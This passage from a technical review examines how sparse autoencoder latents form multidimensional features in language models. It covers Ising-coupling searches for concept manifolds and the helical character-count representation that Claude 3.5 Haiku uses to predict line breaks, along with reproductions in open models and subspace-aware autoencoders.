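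The finding of independence also depends partly on the method, since the number of latents without links depends on the researchers' cutoff for weak links. Pairs that fire together less often than chance are not independent either. Some will be unrelated, such as latents for poetry and for Python code, but others could be latents for different values of one variable, such as the days of the week, which exclude each other.

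Grouping by joint firing also misses latents that a comparison of directions would find. One group at layer 0 of Gemma covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction that separates number words from other tokens. The latent that fires most strongly on "one" points closer to that direction than any other latent does, but it rarely fires with the other number latents, which they suspect is due to absorption.

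At a coarse scale, joint firing and direction agree. Li and colleagues clustered the latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B by how often they fire within the same 256 tokens, and again by cosine similarity. The two clusterings agreed far more than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations in one test. That is strong evidence that the agreement isn't due to chance, but it doesn't measure how close the agreement is. The clusters are also very broad, like the split between code and English. And latents that fire within the same 256 tokens may not fire on the same token. For example, when the model reads a timetable, the latents for Monday and Thursday may fire within a few words of each other even if they never fire together.

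### Groups across layers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, extended grouping by joint firing to latents in different layers of Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model short prompts that ask, for example, for the capital of China. In each layer, they kept the five most active latents at every token. They linked a latent to one in the next layer if the correlation of their values over the prompt's tokens was above 0.9. They then dropped latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and grouped the remaining latents that were connected by links.

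A prompt about China's capital yielded one group of latents for China and another for capital cities. The China group was the same when the prompt asked about the currency. To test the groups, the researchers set the latents for China to zero and raised those for Nigeria, after which the model named Abuja as the capital. Across ten countries, replacing the country worked 96% of the time, replacing the relation (capital, currency or language) 93%, and replacing both 90%. With only the most influential latent for each country and relation, the rates were 83%, 83% and 75%.

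The improvement shows that a single latent misses something, but not that the group describes a multi-dimensional feature. A group has latents in many layers, while the baseline has one latent in one layer, so the group might do better only because it repeats the same edit across layers. The correlations also come from prompts of a few dozen tokens, in which any two latents that fire only on the word "China" will correlate almost perfectly. The researchers chose by hand which groups stood for which concept. The method also worked less well for transformations of verbs, such as the past tense or an antonym, where replacing both the verb and the transformation succeeded only 19% of the time.

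### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

These studies find groups without first saying what a group should look like if the feature behind it is a circle or a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, begin there. They treat an activation as a sum of points on several feature manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

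Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of feature $i$, $m_i$ is the point on it that matches the current input, and $f_i$ places that point in the activation space. $S$ is the small set of active features. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, the formula would add a point on the weekday circle to a point on a temperature curve. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The paper uses this description as a case in which one can prove things, and does not claim that language models fit it exactly.

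A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of quantities needed to specify a point on it. Its embedding dimension, $k$, is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains it. A circle, for example, has intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension two. A group of latents has to span all $k$ dimensions of that subspace.

An SAE achieves subspace capture if a fixed group $G$ of at most $k$ latents reconstructs the whole manifold to within some small error $\varepsilon$:

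$$\Big\lVert x_m - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(x_m)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x_m \text{ on the manifold.}$$

An SAE can represent a variable with the same latents firing for every value, so that their activations act as coordinates. It can also tile the manifold, with different latents covering different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues describe two forms of tiling. In shattering, the stretches hardly overlap, as when seven latents each fire on a different day of the week. In dilution, several latents fire at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. A diluted weekday circle might have twenty latents, some for a single day, some for two or three neighbouring days and some for the weekend, with five or six active on any one day. All three arrangements can reconstruct the circle accurately, so we can't use the SAE's reconstruction error to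 tell which one it has learned.

### When can a small group capture a manifold?

The paper's recovery theorem gives a sufficient condition. It depends on the coherence $\mu$ of the dictionary, the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions. Suppose that some $k$ latents span exactly the subspace of the manifold, that the reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$, and that

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

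Then those $k$ latents capture the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the coherence must be below 1/3, so any two directions in the dictionary must be more than about 70.5° apart. For a manifold that needs five dimensions, the coherence must be below 1/9, which raises the minimum angle to about 83.6°.

The condition comes from earlier work on sparse coding. We can derive it by imagining an encoder that picks latents one at a time, always taking the best match. Suppose the activation is a sum of $k$ directions of length 1, and the largest coefficient is $a$. The match between the activation and the latent with that coefficient is at least $a - (k-1)\mu a$, since each of the other $k-1$ latents can cancel at most $\mu a$. The match for any latent outside these $k$ is at most $k\mu a$. The encoder's first pick is therefore sure to be one of the $k$ if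 $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above. The same condition makes the spark of the dictionary greater than $2k$, so the sparse code is unique.

A dictionary that tiles a circle cannot meet the condition. Three latents in a plane lie along three lines through the origin, and two of those lines must be within 60° of each other, so the coherence is at least 0.5. For the seven evenly spaced weekday latents, the coherence is 0.90, the absolute cosine between days three apart. Even capture is difficult for a real SAE, which generally needs three latents to cover a plane, one more than $k$.

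Coherence is also a property of the whole dictionary, so two similar latents anywhere are enough to violate the condition. Engels and colleagues found many pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 in the SAE for Mistral 7B, so that SAE fails the condition even for $k = 2$. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder that picks latents one by one, whereas a real encoder computes them all at once. The theorem therefore gives conditions that would guarantee capture, but little reason to expect capture in practice.

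### Reading the regime from the couplings

To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They reduce each latent to $s_i = +1$ if it fires and $s_i = -1$ if it does not, and fit the probability of each firing pattern:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$, with all the others held fixed. If $J_{ij} = 0.5$, the odds that latent $i$ fires are about 7.4 times higher when latent $j$ fires than when it doesn't. If $J_{ij} = -0.5$, they are lower by the same factor.

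Conditioning on the other latents removes some misleading links. Suppose a latent for weather reports often fires with a latent for "cold" and with a latent for "Tuesday". The "cold" and "Tuesday" latents will then fire together more often than chance, but their coupling can still be zero after conditioning on the weather latent. This only works if the SAE has a latent for the common cause. Otherwise, two concepts that often occur together in text will look like parts of one feature.

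Each way of representing a manifold should leave a different pattern of couplings:

| Representation | Latents in the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace capture | About $k$ | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | Mixed |

Under capture, all the latents fire together. Under shattering, each one excludes the others. Under dilution, latents for the same stretch of the manifold fire together, while those for distant stretches exclude each other. The search therefore starts by looking for communities of strongly coupled latents, ignoring whether the couplings are positive or negative. It then uses PCA to check that each community varies in only a few dimensions. This avoids the main weakness of the Jaccard score, because the search can link Monday and Thursday through their mutual exclusion.

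But exclusion between rare latents is hard to measure. If two independent latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they should fire together about once in 100 million tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens would probably contain no joint firings whether or not the latents exclude each other. The model also discards how strongly each latent fires, which carried much of the meaning in Gemma's group for amounts.

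### A test on known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data. They made six versions each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They rescaled the resulting 48 manifolds to equal size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point in the evaluation set was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per data point.

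To measure capture, they kept only the latents whose decoder directions best explained a manifold and checked how much of the manifold's variation those latents could reconstruct. Keeping as many latents as the embedding dimension gave the best reconstruction when the SAE used about four active latents, and worse reconstruction when it used fewer or more. With many active latents, the SAE moved into dilution, but the Ising couplings still grouped the latents into blocks that matched the true manifolds, and decoding each block reproduced the shapes.

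The best result at four active latents is puzzling. The shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four of them takes about ten latents, but an SAE with four active latents has only one for each. The blocks of couplings were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to what the theory predicts. With few active latents, the manifolds shared latents and the blocks were weak, so these results do not show the clean mutual exclusion that defines shattering. The test is also fairly easy in one respect, because the 48 manifolds need about 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available. A language model presumably has to fit in far more features than it has dimensions.

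### Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers next studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They wrote prompts in which one variable changes, such as the temperature, a person's age, the year or the colour that a code stands for. PCA of the activations showed smooth curves and surfaces, and moving an activation along some of these curves and surfaces changed the model's output gradually. The researchers trained five types of SAE on the layer: a standard SAE with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents, except for Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Most of the SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents.

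None of this produced compact capture. As the researchers added latents to the group for a manifold, the reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. This result is averaged over manifolds and SAE types, so some SAEs could still have captured a few manifolds compactly. But the activity of individual latents also points to tiling. For the days of the week, the researchers sampled points from the space around the circle and noted which latent was most active at each. The latents divided the space into regions for different days, with boundaries that depended on the SAE type. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports similarly localised latents on a circle and a helix for three of the same SAE types.

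For the years, the researchers plotted tuning curves, a tool from neuroscience that shows how strongly a unit responds to each value of a variable. Many latents had smooth, overlapping curves. Some carried information about the decade, while others fired on years with the same last digit. This second group responds to many separate stretches of the manifold, so not every latent corresponds to a single stretch. The pattern may come partly from Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits numbers into pieces of at most three digits. "1987" therefore ends in a separate token for "7", and the researchers took their activations from the last token.

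Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives an example from the temperature curve. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the latents belong to the same scale.

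### Five measures of likeness

If SAEs dilute manifolds, the choice of similarity measure for grouping latents matters a great deal. Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder directions are a poor measure in every regime. Under capture, the latents that span a subspace may be nearly orthogonal. Under tiling, latents for neighbouring stretches of the manifold need not point in similar directions. The point about tiling is weaker, because neighbouring latents do point in similar directions when they are spread evenly around a circle, as in the weekday example, and become more similar as the number of latents grows.

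They compared five measures on latents from Llama:

- the cosine similarity of the decoder directions;
- conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent fires given that another does;
- the Pearson correlation of the latents' values;
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with what chance would predict;
- the Ising couplings.

One comparison of similarity measures used three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and the three latents that best described each. The test was whether a measure gave high scores to pairs of latents from the same manifold and low scores to pairs from different manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate them.

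This is the most direct evidence that joint firing is a better guide than direction, but it rests on only nine latents, which form 36 pairs, nine of them within a manifold. The way the researchers chose these latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the paper, they add latents one at a time, picking the one that best explains what the earlier ones missed. If they did the same here, they were less likely to choose latents with similar directions. Cosine clustering did find whole weekday groups in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, so its failure on three weekday latents in another model does not show that it would miss the complete group. Conditional co-activation, which is much simpler than the Ising model, did about as well, so the test also does not show that the Ising model is worth the extra work.

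Suvorikova and colleagues give a reason to distrust measures that compare latents only by joint firing or only by decoder direction. They compare two latents by how removing each one changes the model's output on the same inputs. If the output depends linearly on the activation, the similarity of those changes is the joint firing $\rho$ multiplied by the cosine between the two decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them. This cosine can be 1 even if the original directions are perpendicular. So latents that fire together may still have unrelated effects, and the angle between their decoder directions may not show whether they do. Real models are not linear, so the formula holds only approximately, for small changes.

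Decoder directions are also useful for plotting a group of latents. With the three latents for days and the three for colours, Bhalla and colleagues got the most faithful shape by projecting the original activations onto the span of the decoder directions. Decoding the latents, or plotting their values directly as Clarke and colleagues did, gave a less faithful shape.

### Searching without labels

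The researchers finally ran the whole search on a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, without specifying which manifolds to look for. The search found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine variables they had studied with prompts. It also found a new manifold, which they call epistemic uncertainty, that represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This manifold is still only a hypothesis about the model, because the paper's steering experiments cover only temperature, age, years, colours and days.

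Bhalla and colleagues say that recovering manifolds from a trained SAE is possible but unreliable, because many latents respond to several things at once and blur the pattern of joint firing. Dilution, which they found in Llama, makes this worse. Capture and shattering produce couplings of a consistent sign, which form clear communities, but dilution produces couplings of mixed sign, which do not. Bhalla and colleagues regard the search as a workaround until there are SAEs that treat a whole manifold as one unit. Goodfire is developing such SAEs, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the mixed results of its own search support it.

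## The case for reading latents and geometry together: counting characters in a line

Bhalla and colleagues treat tiling as a shortcoming of current SAEs because it scatters one manifold over many latents. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a curve and the family of latents that tiles it are two descriptions of the same representation, each useful for different purposes. Their evidence is a detailed study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, predicts where a line of text will break.

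### The task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. Its input is only a sequence of tokens, with nothing to mark how many characters each one has. To predict the newline, it has to combine the number of characters in the line so far, the maximum line width and the length of the next word.

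The paper's main example is a prompt with a line width of 50 characters. The current line ends in "called" and has 42 characters, so eight are left. The likely continuation, "aluminum.", needs ten characters, including the space before it, so the model should predict a newline.

The researchers tested Haiku on ordinary prose that they had stripped of newlines and rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

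### Ten latents for the count

The dictionary in this study was a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million latents. A plain SAE reads and reconstructs the activations of one layer, while a crosscoder covers many layers. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct it at that layer and later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. If a quantity stays in the residual stream from layer 2 to layer 10, one set of latents may represent it at all nine layers, whereas plain SAEs would need to learn a new set at each layer.

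The researchers began with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the latents active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, two latents active on the word "called" seemed to track position in the line, one firing at about 35 to 55 characters and the other at about 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers averaged every latent's value at each character count and picked ten whose averages varied strongly and smoothly with the count.

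Each of the ten latents responds to a range of counts. The ranges get wider towards the end of long lines, and they overlap, so two or three latents are usually active at once. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons that fire when a mouse is in a particular spot.

The latents for the character count may have natural positions, unlike latents spread evenly around a circle. Crosscoders of three different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, and the researchers suggest that the start of the line anchors them. However, they also found some feature splitting. Three latents fire between about 20 and 45 characters, but one does so at every line width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

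### The curve

To see the shape behind the latents, the researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 vectors, one per count. Using PCA, they found that six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among these averages, and they call these dimensions the character count subspace. In the first three dimensions, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three they twist in a more complicated way. The 95% applies only to the averages, because individual activations also vary for many reasons unrelated to the count.

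When the researchers decoded only the ten latents and averaged the results by count, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. Between those directions, the two or three active latents combine to produce the curve.

A simpler test, a linear probe, would have missed the curve. The probe predicts the count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, but it measures only how the representation advances along one direction. A curve that twists in several dimensions can still advance steadily along one direction, so the high $R^2$ doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single line.

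### Why the curve bends

If a model represented character counts along a straight line, it would have to either crowd the counts together or make the vectors for high counts very long. Long vectors don't help much, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. If the line is a ray from the origin, the vectors on it differ only in length, and rescaling removes most of that difference.

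A rough calculation shows how much bending helps. Suppose 150 counts have to fit into vectors of length 1 or less. If we space them evenly along a line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart. Around a circle of radius 1, they are 0.042 apart. With five dimensions, we can use the curve

$$v(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\,\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\big),$$

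where $\theta$ goes once around the circle as the count runs through its 150 values. Every vector still has length 1, but the last two coordinates go around twice, which makes the curve longer. Neighbours are now 0.059 apart, more than four times as far as on the line.

This curve, a simplified version of a construction in the paper, also shows where "ringing" comes from, the pattern in which similarity between counts falls with distance, turns negative and then becomes positive again. The cosine between two counts separated by an angle $\Delta$ is $(1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos2\Delta)/5$. It starts at 1, falls to 0 for counts 30 apart and to −0.25 for counts 45 apart, returns to 0 at 60, and reaches 0.2 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the average activations, in the decoder directions of the ten latents, and in the weights of probes trained to recognise each count.

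Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those for neighbouring counts and orthogonal to all the others. That is easy in 150 dimensions, but with far fewer dimensions the model has to approximate a sharp peak of similarity with a few broad waves, which leave ripples on either side. The same ripples appeared when the researchers simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelling the rest.

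Ringing arises easily, so it is weak evidence for any particular counting algorithm. It also complicates grouping latents, because two latents for the same count variable can have a negative cosine similarity. A search that groups latents by direction would have to link them through the latents in between, as with the days of the week.

### From token lengths to a count

The model builds the count from token lengths, which its initial token vectors already encode. Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the adding. At each position, a head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that sum to 1, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

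In the version of the paper archived in January 2026, Gurnee and colleagues give a toy example of how a head can count this way. By default, the head puts all its weight on the last newline, which contributes nothing to the output. Each token after the newline takes a small share $\alpha$ of the weight and contributes a vector in a fixed direction, with a length proportional to the token's number of characters. If the tokens so far have lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_j$, the output has length

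$$\alpha(\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_j),$$

which is proportional to the character count. This works for at most $1/\alpha$ tokens, after which no weight remains on the newline. It also produces only a ray.

Haiku's heads work in a similar way, but each covers a different part of the line of text. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. In effect, it multiplies the estimated number of tokens by an average length of about four characters and corrects for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch earlier or later. The output of each layer-0 head lies almost on a straight line, but the heads change their output at different counts, so their sum traces a curve. Heads in layer 1 refine this estimate.

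The five main attention heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. This account leaves out the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the other main component of each layer, because the attention heads affect the count about four times as much.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model also needs the line width. At each newline, it stores the length of the line that just ended, again along a curve tiled by a family of latents. An attention head can then compare the character count at the current token with the width stored at an earlier newline to determine how close the current line is to its limit.

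An attention head measures how well two tokens match by multiplying their activations by two learned matrices and taking the dot product of the results. The simplest case has the counts on one circle, with $u(i)$ as the point for count $i$ and $T$ as the number of counts in a full turn. If the head rotates the current count by $\epsilon$ steps, its match with a line of width $k$ is

$$\big(R_\epsilon\, u(i)\big)\cdot u(k) = \cos\frac{2\pi\,(k - i - \epsilon)}{T}.$$

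Here $R_\epsilon$ is the rotation. The match is best when $k = i + \epsilon$, which means exactly $\epsilon$ characters are left. The same head therefore works for any line width. This would be impossible in one dimension, because the product of two numbers grows as either number grows and has no peak at a particular difference.

Haiku has several "boundary heads" that do this on its more complicated curves. To measure the effect, Gurnee and colleagues trained one probe for each character count and one for each line width. In the residual stream, the two sets of probe directions are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25, and each count best matches the same width. After a boundary head's matrices act on them, the highest cosine is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer shows almost no such structure.

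The head can only perform this "twist" if a linear map can slide the curve along itself. Such a map exists for curves made of sines and cosines, but generally not for the curves in the sphere simulation. Haiku's count curve is close to a curve made of sines and cosines. They capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible.

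The model needs more than one boundary head to estimate the space left in a line. The first head described gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Two others in the same layer twist the curve by different amounts, and their outputs change most over other distances. Together, the three heads produce a curve on which each distance has its own position. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the average activations for characters remaining. The researchers think a smaller subspace suffices here because the model has fewer values to tell apart.

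### The decision to break the line

Late in the model, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. If we treat them as the two axes of a graph, each combination is a point, and a straight boundary separates the points where the word is too long to fit from the rest. A later layer can therefore use a simple threshold to decide whether to break the line.

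The researchers found such a boundary in the average activations, using spaces and words of up to 15 characters, and then applied it to individual tokens. It predicted whether a newline came next with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random position before a newline scored higher than a random position elsewhere 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word, which the averages left out because they were computed using the word that actually followed. The account also doesn't explain how the model handles words of several tokens.

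The attribution graph for "aluminum" shows the same step in terms of latents. One latent for an approaching boundary and another for the word "aluminum" feed a third latent, which fires when the next word is too long for the line. This third latent raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

### Interventions on the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count subspace in two ways. In the first, they zeroed the activation's component along the top principal components of the count averages at a single early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on other tokens. As a control, they ablated a random subspace of the same dimension. The control is rather weak, because the activation varies more along the principal components than along random directions, so removing them is a larger edit. The better evidence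 is that the damage was largely confined to newlines.

The second test changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt without changing the text. At the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers, the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

for the last token. They set the count at the token before it to six less than $c$, to keep the two consistent. They compared this edit with one confined to the six-dimensional subspace, and the smaller edit was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The paper shows the size of both effects only in plots, and the patching covers one prompt.

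Ablating the two-dimensional subspace for the characters remaining also mainly affected newlines, and patching it changed the prediction for "aluminum". Ablating a subspace can damage other features that share some of its directions. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less of a problem for the count, because it is active on nearly every token and so is harder to store in superposition with other features.

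They also used the mechanism to predict an error. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in code diffs, where it can mark a new starting point for the count. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested in the same places lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and many of these also shifted the heads' attention. These results support the account of the attention heads but don't directly test the six-dimensional subspace.

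### How much credit the latents deserve

The latents helped mainly by showing Gurnee and colleagues what to look for. The researchers first tried to study the task with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They didn't know to distinguish the line width from the character count, didn't expect to find the width only at newlines, and had begun with one-dimensional probes. The attribution graph separated these quantities and pointed to the first boundary head. The researchers doubt they could have understood the mechanism without the latents.

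The six-dimensional subspace, however, came from PCA of the 150 averages, not from the latents, and the interventions used that subspace instead of the span of the latents' decoder directions. The researchers knew the correct character count for every token and used it to compute the averages, train the probes and choose the ten latents. They did not find the latents by clustering their directions or firing patterns. The study therefore shows that a good group of latents exists for this variable, but not that a search without labels would find it. Because decoding the group reproduces the curve, a search that found the group would probably find the subspace too.

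Inspecting the latents one by one was not enough either, because dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and their differences became clear only on text with known line widths. This kind of test is easy for a character count but much harder for a variable nobody has thought to measure.

Gurnee and colleagues say that describing the mechanism only through latents carries a "complexity tax". Describing a boundary head this way would require listing how strongly each count latent interacts with each width latent. Geometrically, the head twists one curve to align with another. This description is much shorter, and it agrees with the first up to the crosscoder's reconstruction error. The researchers call their study an existence proof, not a general recipe, and want methods that find such curves automatically.

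### Attempts to reproduce it in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same structure in seven open models. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, trained a linear probe for the character count at each layer, and ran PCA on the averages at the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ of the probe | Variance in three dimensions |
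|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The general picture held in most of the models, where the averages formed a smooth curve in a few dimensions. GPT-2 was the main exception. Even its largest version predicted only 19.7% of the newlines, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia 410M, so a model's training data may matter more than its size here.

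The results also extend the original finding from a crosscoder to ordinary SAEs. In Llama and Gemma 2, Sinii and Balagansky found latents that each peak at a particular count, and the peaks of the top 20 cover almost the whole line. Projecting the averages onto the subspace spanned by the decoder directions of selected latents nearly reproduced the curve. This shows that the directions span the right subspace, but not that the latents' activations are accurate enough to reconstruct the curve. Automatically generated descriptions of the latents often omitted their role in counting.

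Unlike in Haiku, the count in the open models is clearest after the first two layers, and three dimensions hold about as much variance as six do in Haiku. The open models may use fewer dimensions because their count is less precise. If counts are spread evenly over a line of 150 characters, an $R^2$ of 0.791 leaves a typical error of about 20 characters, compared with 5 for the separate probes for each count in Haiku. The extra dimensions could also matter more than their variance suggests, since small bends help to separate neighbouring counts.

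Part of the disagreement about layers may come from the test. When every line has the same width, the characters so far and the characters remaining add up to roughly 150, so a probe for one also detects the other. A probe for the characters so far that does best in the middle layers could be detecting the later estimate of the characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the line width.

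*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a related discrepancy in Gemma 3 4B. The spiral appears only at layers 18 to 22, which is consistent with the best layer in the table. However, interventions on the count subspace have a stronger effect on the output in layers 0 to 5. In this model, the intervention results fit the original account better than the plots do.

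Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, give causal evidence from Llama 3.1 8B. When they set the count subspace at layer 5 to zero, the model's line breaks on 150-character lines went from 7.6 to 22.5 characters away from the right place. But removing only the directions that frame the helix had little effect within the normal range, so the model may rely on parts of the subspace that the idealised helix leaves out.

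Todd and colleagues also trained small adjustments to Llama's weights to bring its count representation closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct output. With at least five earlier lines as examples, the average errors of the two trained versions were within about 0.4 characters of each other. These results are good evidence that the helix is connected to the behaviour. However, when Todd and colleagues patched sharpened representations from trained models back into the original model, they didn't recover the improvement. The training must also have changed something outside the subspace it targeted, so its success doesn't show that a cleaner helix alone is enough to improve line breaks.

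## The case for learning subspaces instead of single directions

The studies described so far start from a dictionary of single directions and then group some of its latents into subspaces. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seyed Arshan Dalili and Mehrdad Mahdavi argue that this grouping reverses a split that the SAE itself introduced. Giving each latent one direction assumes that every feature is one-dimensional, so training splits features that have more dimensions. They propose an autoencoder whose basic unit is a subspace, so that it can represent a feature such as the weekday circle without splitting it.

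Dalili and Mahdavi study feature splitting, which can have two causes. A "math" latent may split in a larger dictionary because the model has a separate feature for each branch of math, in which case the larger dictionary is more detailed. But a single multidimensional feature may also spread over many latents, either because a few latents can't reconstruct it or because spreading it lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi prove one result about each of these two reasons for spreading.

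### How many directions a circle takes

The first result counts the directions an SAE needs to represent a feature that lies in a $d$-dimensional subspace, if it may use at most $k$ latents for each point. For the feature's points at distance $t$ from the origin, the $k$-sparse covering number $L^{(k)}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of directions for which every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the span of some $k$ of them. If this number is greater than $k$, different points need different latents, and the feature splits.

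Suppose we reconstruct each point on a circle of radius 1 using one active direction. A point at an angle $\theta$ from a line through the origin is at distance $\sin\theta$ from that line. If we allow an error of 10%, each line covers the points within 5.7° of it, on both sides and at both ends. That is about 23° of the circle, so we need 16 directions. At an error of 5%, each line covers only 11.5° and we need 32. If two directions can be active at once, any two perpendicular ones reconstruct the whole circle exactly.

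These numbers apply when activations can be negative. An SAE latent's activation can't be, so the latent covers only one of the two directions along its line. Covering the circle therefore takes 32 latents at 10% error and 63 at 5% if only one fires at a time. If two can fire at once, three latents are enough.

For larger subspaces and $k < d$, the researchers prove that

$$L^{(k)}(\varepsilon) \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

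where $C$ does not depend on the error. The proof compares areas. From $N$ directions, we can choose at most $kN^k$ sets of up to $k$. The span of each set comes close to a band of points on the sphere, and the area of this band is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. Together the bands must cover the feature, so $N^k$ has to grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$. Taking the $k$-th root gives the exponent. For a feature of six dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 if one latent may fire, by 4 if two may, and by 2 if three may. Once six directions may be active, a basis reconstructs every point exactly.

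The bound requires the feature to fill at least a patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle meets this condition, but seven separate weekday points do not. Neither does the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which needs six dimensions but is still a curve. For a smooth curve, halving the error only about doubles the number of directions needed, even with one active latent. The bound extends to activations that contain several features only if the whole activation uses fewer latents than one feature has dimensions, which will rarely be true for an SAE with dozens of active latents.

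### Why extra directions lower the loss

Even when enough latents are allowed to fire, an L1 penalty favours extra directions. The earlier comparison of four and seven weekday latents illustrated this, and Dalili and Mahdavi prove it for any dictionary that consists of a feature's basis.

Suppose the dictionary has two perpendicular directions, the L1 weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error plus the L1 penalty. A point on the unit circle halfway between the two directions has coordinates of 0.71 and 0.71. The penalty shrinks both to 0.61, and the loss is 0.131. If we add a third direction that passes through the point, the point can be encoded with a single activation of 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.095, although the dictionary still spans the same plane.

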